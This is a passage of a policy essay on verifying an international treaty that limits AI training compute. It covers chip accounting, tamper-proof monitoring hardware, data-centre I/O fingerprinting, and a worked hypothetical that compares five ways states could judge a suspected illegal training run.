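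Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, makes counting even harder. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities but none of its parameters. The drafters should make a policy choice, before anyone is accused, about whether the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total.

Missing chips would not prove a forbidden run either. If a register shows that a company received 12,000 H100s and inspectors find 11,400, the other 600 could have passed the MIRI limit in about seven weeks, or they could have broken down and been scrapped. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or even presume from it that the party has broken the main rule. Treating an owner who cooperates but kept poor records this way would be harsh, and the IAEA's weaker kind of finding would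 be fairer.

### Equipment that both rivals could trust

The most informative records are also the most dangerous to share. A rival with full access to a data centre could copy a valuable model or learn how the army uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a scheme suitable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets. Researchers therefore want equipment that can confirm an operator followed the rules without revealing anything else. But China and the United States would each suspect the other's device of spying or giving false answers.

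*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This processor could report on the chip's work or enforce rules on it, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. If other states could change the rules, they could control the chip as well as monitor it. Few governments would want that in a military data centre, so an agreement would have a better chance if it began with devices that only report.

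Both sides would also have to trust the second processor and the factory that made it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production. It finds that no single technique provides enough protection and recommends combining several.

Progress has been slower than the most hopeful estimates. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among ideas that need further research and have no working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that counters built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be in enough chips. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL)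 expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow, according to HAIGL's *hardware ai governance lab*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed so that neither side has to rely on the other's electronics. Everything that enters or leaves the data centre passes through a gateway, which calculates a hash of the contents, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors can pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

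Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends and can check it. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides help generate them and neither can control the result. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the records. If an operator misreported one in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including a false one.

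The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues is probably the most promising answer to the problem of mutual suspicion. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they had not tested a physical one when they published the design. The gateway would make it difficult to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but would not prevent the computation. It also works only if the building has no other connection to the outside, so somebody would have to physically guard against one. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, which they regard as the largest remaining gap.

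The design also still needs a secure place to examine the data. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both rivals have verified, perhaps on neutral ground, where approved programs could test one side's records without revealing them to the other. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

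An agreement signed before then would need a cruder fallback. Under the US–China draft, if the technical body finds that the available methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. Rivals can check that a building is idle without trusting each other's electronics. But switching off chips that run hospital software or a bank's customer service would be very expensive, so owners would press the judge to accept weaker evidence.

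### Who would hold which evidence

A common body with inspectors would know most about declared sites. It could use the same methods everywhere, and other parties could examine its reports. It would know much less about undeclared sites and would rely on governments for tips about them. A government may hold back what it knows to protect a source, or pass on only what damages a rival. A tip is most useful if it tells inspectors where to collect their own evidence, as at Turquzabad. Inspectors would have to move much faster in an AI case, since a small cluster of chips is easier to remove than traces of uranium.

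A major power might correctly identify a hidden run months before any inspector but have no evidence it could safely show to other governments. Under the MIRI rule that gives the United States and China all the technical body's data, those two would be best placed to judge, because each could compare the inspectors' findings with its own intelligence. Governments on a wider council would have at most one of those two sources.

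Most smaller countries have neither spies in foreign laboratories nor large data centres of their own. According to research Ansari cites, countries without much AI hardware are unlikely to be able to influence AI by controlling computing. Smaller countries can still buy commercial satellite pictures, and Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much outsiders can learn from permits and company documents. These sources would help them judge a claim about a large new site, but not a claim about what its chips were computing.

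Equipment that both the United States and China trusted would help third countries too. If American and Chinese devices recorded the same hash for the same data, other governments would have good reason to believe the record, because the two rivals would have little incentive to tell the same lie. Matching records would help less if both powers had agreed to overlook a run. A common body should therefore have its own right to demand and check the underlying data, and its staff should include engineers from other countries.

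A few smaller countries would have evidence that the great powers need. The Netherlands could report where ASML's machines went, and South Korea could report most of the production of fast memory. Taiwan has the most important factory records, but Beijing considers it part of China and would almost certainly refuse to let it join as a state. The drafters would have to find another way to give inspectors access to TSMC's factories, or the count of new chips would lack the company's production data.

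## One suspected training run judged under five arrangements

Whoever holds the evidence still has to use it in time and without too many mistakes. The windowless building that state A noticed in state B is an invented case that lets us put numbers on both speed and accuracy. Suppose both states have accepted the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the building draws the same power day and night. It houses either 10,000 H100-equivalents training a forbidden model or a harmless cryptocurrency mine, and A cannot tell which from outside.

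### How much time a judge has

The times below assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

How soon the run passes the limit depends on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent of full speed when they estimate the cost of training runs, and at that rate 10,000 chips would pass the limit in 56 hours. Their draft also counts every operation in whatever number format the developer uses. H100s perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations in their standard rating, so an 8-bit run at 40 per cent of full speed would pass the limit in about 35 hours, less than the 36 hours B has just to acknowledge a complaint.

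B has five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors, which makes six days, not counting any time the council spends debating. At 40 per cent of full speed, a site with more than about 4,900 chips would pass the limit in that time, even if A complained the moment the run began.

A could save most of that time, because Article X of both drafts lets a party request an inspection without waiting for an explanation. If the council voted within a day, inspectors could enter the site two days after A's request. Neither draft sets the council such a deadline, but If Anyone Builds It's treaty has a suitable rule for rule changes. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours on a change the technical staff propose, it must vote.

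A hidden site is also unlikely to be both very fast and very hard to find, because the data halls that could pass the limit within hours are the hardest to hide. The fastest violation would probably occur if the owner of a large declared data centre suddenly began a forbidden run, and inspectors should already be there.

The drafters deliberately set the limit low, so training does not necessarily become dangerous as soon as it passes 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants a powerful model would keep training well past that point, and a judge who acts too late to prevent the breach may still be able to prevent most of the training.

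### What one alarm is worth

Nobody has published how often intelligence agencies would misjudge a data centre, so the error rates here are assumptions too. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious buildings like this one contain a forbidden run, and that A's analysts raise an alarm at 80 per cent of those and at 5 per cent of the rest.

Among 2,000 such buildings, 100 are guilty and 1,900 are innocent. A raises an alarm at 80 of the guilty buildings and 95 of the innocent ones, so only 46 per cent of its alarms are right. A's analysts are fairly good, but most of their alarms are false because innocent buildings outnumber guilty ones 19 to 1.

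A second state, with its own sources and the same error rates, examines those 175 buildings. It raises an alarm at 64 of the buildings with a violation and about 5 of those without one. When both states raise an alarm, the chance that the violation is real rises to 93 per cent.

If the second state only repeats what A told it, the chance stays at 46 per cent. Even a one-in-ten chance that the second alarm is a repeat lowers the 93 per cent to 83, and a one-in-two chance lowers it to 59.

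The starting assumption about B also matters. If only 1 per cent of such buildings housed a violation, one alarm would imply a 14 per cent chance of a real violation, and two independent alarms 72 per cent. If 20 per cent did, one alarm would imply an 80 per cent chance. Two governments could therefore accept the same intelligence and still disagree because one already thought B was likely to cheat.

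### Ten states that can each act alone

If any of ten states may act on its own alarm, an innocent building is safe only when all ten clear it. The chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one state acts by mistake. Among the 2,000 buildings, the states would act against nearly all of the 100 guilty ones but also about 760 innocent ones, so fewer than one action in eight would be justified.

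*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most extreme judgement in the group decides what happens, and larger groups produce more extreme judgements. This happens even though every actor in the model wants what is best for all. In one example, four such actors are enough for about an even chance that at least one goes ahead with a harmful action.

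A veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the least convinced member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example. If ten states must all agree before anyone acts, they catch a violation only when all ten detect it, which happens 11 per cent of the time. If the accused party has a veto and always uses it, they catch none of its violations.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that not every group of actors suffers from the unilateralist's curse. A careful state would allow for the chance that it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept that perfectly rational actors could correct for the curse without talking to one another, by asking what their evidence would mean if everyone else had decided not to act.

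In a simple version of this correction, each of the ten states would wait for two independent sources of its own before acting. On paper, that would cut the chance of any state acting against a building where no violation had occurred from 40 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and the states would still catch almost every real violation. But the correction depends on the most suspicious government holding back, and that government may also want an excuse to resume its own training.

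Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice against acting alone, which is that some people who defied the majority were right to do so. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Similarly, A might be the only state with an informant inside the building, and a council vote could overrule the one member that knew the truth.

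### When a majority does better

The best-known argument for voting on a question of fact comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his theorem assumes each voter is more likely than not to be right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. As more voters join, the majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty. Similarly, the more often you toss a coin weighted towards heads, the more likely it is that most of the tosses will be heads.

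With the error rates above, a majority of 15 independent judges would catch 99.6 per cent of buildings in violation and wrongly condemn fewer than one compliant building in five million. No real council would do this well, because neither the error rates nor the judges' independence can safely be assumed.

If B hides its chips well, each judge might detect only 40 per cent of violations. A majority of 15 judges would then catch 21 per cent, about half as many as one judge working alone. If four votes were enough, the council would catch 91 per cent of the guilty buildings and wrongly flag about one innocent building in 180. Four votes are too few to condemn a state, but they could reasonably be enough to send inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state's request for an inspection succeed unless a large majority objects.

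The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret ballots do not make judgements independent, because voters may have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. For example, analysts who rely on power readings may all mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a data centre. If all 15 members decide from A's file and believe whatever it concludes, the council has the same error rates as A alone, and adding more such members would not change them.

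Considering only cases in which the evidence is the same can justify the theorem's independence assumption, because voters' remaining errors may then be unrelated. But in some of those cases the shared evidence is misleading, and most voters will probably be wrong. The Encyclopedia concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together, and that even a huge group of voters cannot be infallible.

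Alliances create a different problem, because some members vote the same way whatever the evidence. Suppose a finding needs eight votes, B and its allies always vote against it, and the other members judge independently.

| Members who always vote against | Share of violations the council catches |
|---|---|
| B alone | 99% |
| B and three allies | 84% |
| B and five allies | 44% |
| B and six allies | 17% |
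| B and seven allies | None |

A few loyal allies hardly help B, but a slightly larger group can protect it almost completely. Similarly, A's allies could vote for any accusation A makes. Members with no evidence may also decide the result. If only five of the 15 members have useful intelligence and the rest vote against anything they cannot check, A loses by ten votes to five even when all five are right.

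### The building on day ten

To compare the five arrangements, suppose that A becomes suspicious on day 10. If B is guilty, the 10,000 chips started training a 10²⁵ FLOP model on day 0 and would finish on day 29. By day 10 they would have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit.

Each council vote takes one day, B lets approved inspectors in after one day, and they report a day later. Any government that decides to act also needs a day. These assumptions are optimistic. A council that first gave B five days to explain itself would finish on day 19.

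| Arrangement | Earliest action | Evidence used | Share of B's planned training finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party judges | Day 11, by A | A's intelligence | 38% |
| Two rivals must agree | None together; A alone from day 15 | A's intelligence and B's reply | At least 51% |
| A council votes by majority | Day 14, by the council | The inspectors' report | 48% |
| A secretariat reports and parties decide | Day 13, by any party that wants to | The inspectors' report | 44% |
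| Restrictions start on one party's notice | Day 11, by all parties | A's intelligence at first, then the inspectors' report | 38% |

Inspectors would have a much easier job than A's analysts because, under the MIRI drafts, 10,000 undeclared chips would be a breach even if nobody had trained a model on them. The inspectors could start by counting the chips. Suppose they detect 95 per cent of buildings with a violation and wrongly report 1 per cent of those without one. The chance of a violation would then rise from 46 to 99 per cent if they confirmed A's alarm, or fall to 4 per cent if they found nothing.

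### Each party judges for itself

A can act first if it needs nobody's permission. On day 11 it might sabotage the building's cooling system or stop selling chips to B. Sabotage could interrupt a real training run, though B could keep a copy of the unfinished model. A sales ban would not affect chips B already had.

With a 46 per cent chance of a violation and an immediate choice between sabotage and doing nothing, sabotage would make sense for A if missing a real violation were at least 1.2 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. Somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would choose sabotage at a much lower probability. A may instead be able to wait until day 14 for an inspection and a vote. B would complete another 10 per cent of its planned training in the meantime, but A would be much surer of its facts.

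That argument fails if B will not admit inspectors, or if B is close to finishing. With 100,000 chips, B could have completed all 10²⁵ operations before A noticed anything.

Few other governments would be as confident as A. Suppose state C makes parts for AI chips and suspects that A invents charges against one in ten innocent buildings. C would put the chance of a real violation at about 23 per cent, half of A's estimate. A's close allies might accept the accusation anyway, but C would probably keep selling to B. If the building turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, even the allies would be less likely to believe A next time.

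### Two rivals must agree

If A and B are the council's only members, as in the US–China draft, B can block both the inspection and the finding. By day 15, A has B's explanation and is free to judge for itself, but B has completed more than half of its planned training.

The five days may still give A useful evidence, even though they could not produce a determination. An innocent B could invite A to look around, while a guilty one would almost certainly refuse. Some innocent governments would refuse too, to protect a military secret or on principle. If 90 per cent of guilty governments and 30 per cent of innocent ones refused, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 46 to 72 per cent. Other parties could make the same inference if they knew that B had refused, so the agreement should require A and B to publish the request and the reply.

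The arrangement works much better when the accused is a third country. A and B would then both have to raise an alarm, which would catch 64 per cent of violations and wrongly flag one innocent building in 400. Because A and B are rivals, their intelligence services are unlikely to copy each other, so their agreement deserves more trust than agreement between two close allies. The third country might still reject the finding because it had no vote, but its neighbours would find the evidence hard to dismiss.

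### A council votes by majority

The council would vote twice, on day 11 on whether to send inspectors and on day 14 on whether B had broken the agreement. At the first vote, most members would have little evidence except A's file, which A may be unwilling to show in full. By the second, they could read the inspectors' report and ask questions about it. It makes sense to require fewer votes to send inspectors than to find a violation, but the book treaty requires a majority for both.

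Inspectors would improve the decision far more than extra members would. Fifteen governments that trusted A's file would wrongly find a violation at one in 20 innocent sites, while the same governments with a good inspection report would do so at about one in 2,000. They would still all be relying on one report, but they could reduce the remaining risk by letting B's own experts record objections.

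Most parties would probably accept a finding that followed an inspection, and all of them would have to if the agreement made it binding. B and its allies might still call the finding political. If B had six reliable allies on the council, a single sceptic among the other eight members could prevent a finding, and A would then have to decide whether to respect that outcome.

In a similar example from Bostrom and colleagues, five countries could each carry out a project to cool the climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to exclude the fifth, since it would influence the others without giving up anything itself. Under the MIRI drafts, A would be in the fifth country's position, since it could lose the vote and still use force. An AI agreement could instead require any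 accuser to refrain from force until the council has voted, with a deadline so that B's allies could not delay the vote forever.

### A secretariat reports and parties decide

Under this arrangement, inspectors go to the building at A's request, without a vote. They enter on day 11 and report to all parties on day 12, and each government draws its own conclusion. A large majority could be allowed to stop an abusive request, but A would not need majority support for an inspection.

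The report would do most to bring the parties closer together. Before the inspection, A put the chance of a violation at 46 per cent and C put it at 23 per cent. If the inspectors found the chips, A would be 99 per cent sure of a violation and C 97 per cent. C would need to trust only the inspectors, not A. If they found a cryptocurrency mine, both parties would think a violation very unlikely, and A could drop the matter without admitting that its spies had made a mistake.

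Governments would agree less about what to do next. A might stop selling chips to B on day 13 while C waited for others to act first, and B could keep buying from C. Governments might also interpret the report differently. Inspectors can count 10,000 chips in an afternoon, but if B claimed the chips had only been used to answer customers' questions, each government would have to decide from the records how much training had taken place.

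A government that wanted to protect its trade with B would probably choose the most lenient interpretation. The arrangement therefore suits clear violations whose victims can respond on their own, but it would not reliably produce a joint embargo.

### Restrictions start on one party's notice

In the last version, A notifies the other parties, and restrictions begin a day later unless the council votes to stop them. The Iran deal's snapback worked similarly, but here no council member has a veto, and eight of the 15 can end the restrictions at any time.

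The restrictions should be easy to reverse, because they would begin on evidence that is more likely wrong than right. The agreement could require B to switch off the building and admit inspectors while other parties suspend chip deliveries. Both MIRI drafts let the technical staff pause a declared training run if the model shows worrying abilities, but that power would have to be extended to undeclared sites.

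If B obeyed the order, the run would stop on day 11. If B refused, other parties might see from outside that the cooling equipment was still running. They could then tell that B was ignoring the order, even if they had never believed A's original accusation.

A mistaken notice could interrupt B's business for a few days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, losing 10,000 H100s for a week would cost about $3.4 million. A could afford to compensate B if inspectors found nothing illegal, and the prospect of paying might make A check its evidence before issuing a notice. Money would be a poor remedy if the chips ran a hospital's software, so the agreement would need an exception for essential services.

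With ten states able to give notice, a compliant building would still have a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one. The council would have to work quickly, and abstentions would now help the accuser. If six members believed A, five believed B and four abstained, a council that needed eight votes to find a breach would do nothing, but one that needed eight votes to lift restrictions would leave them in place. A could exploit this by accusing B repeatedly, so a party whose notices kept proving false should temporarily lose the right to give notice.

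Most governments would probably tolerate a shutdown of a few days more easily than a finding of guilt, provided the inspectors reported soon afterwards. But B might regard A's notice as an attack on its sovereignty and keep the inspectors out. All parties would then have the same duty to restrict trade with B, though some would deny that the duty existed, as Russia and China did over Iran.
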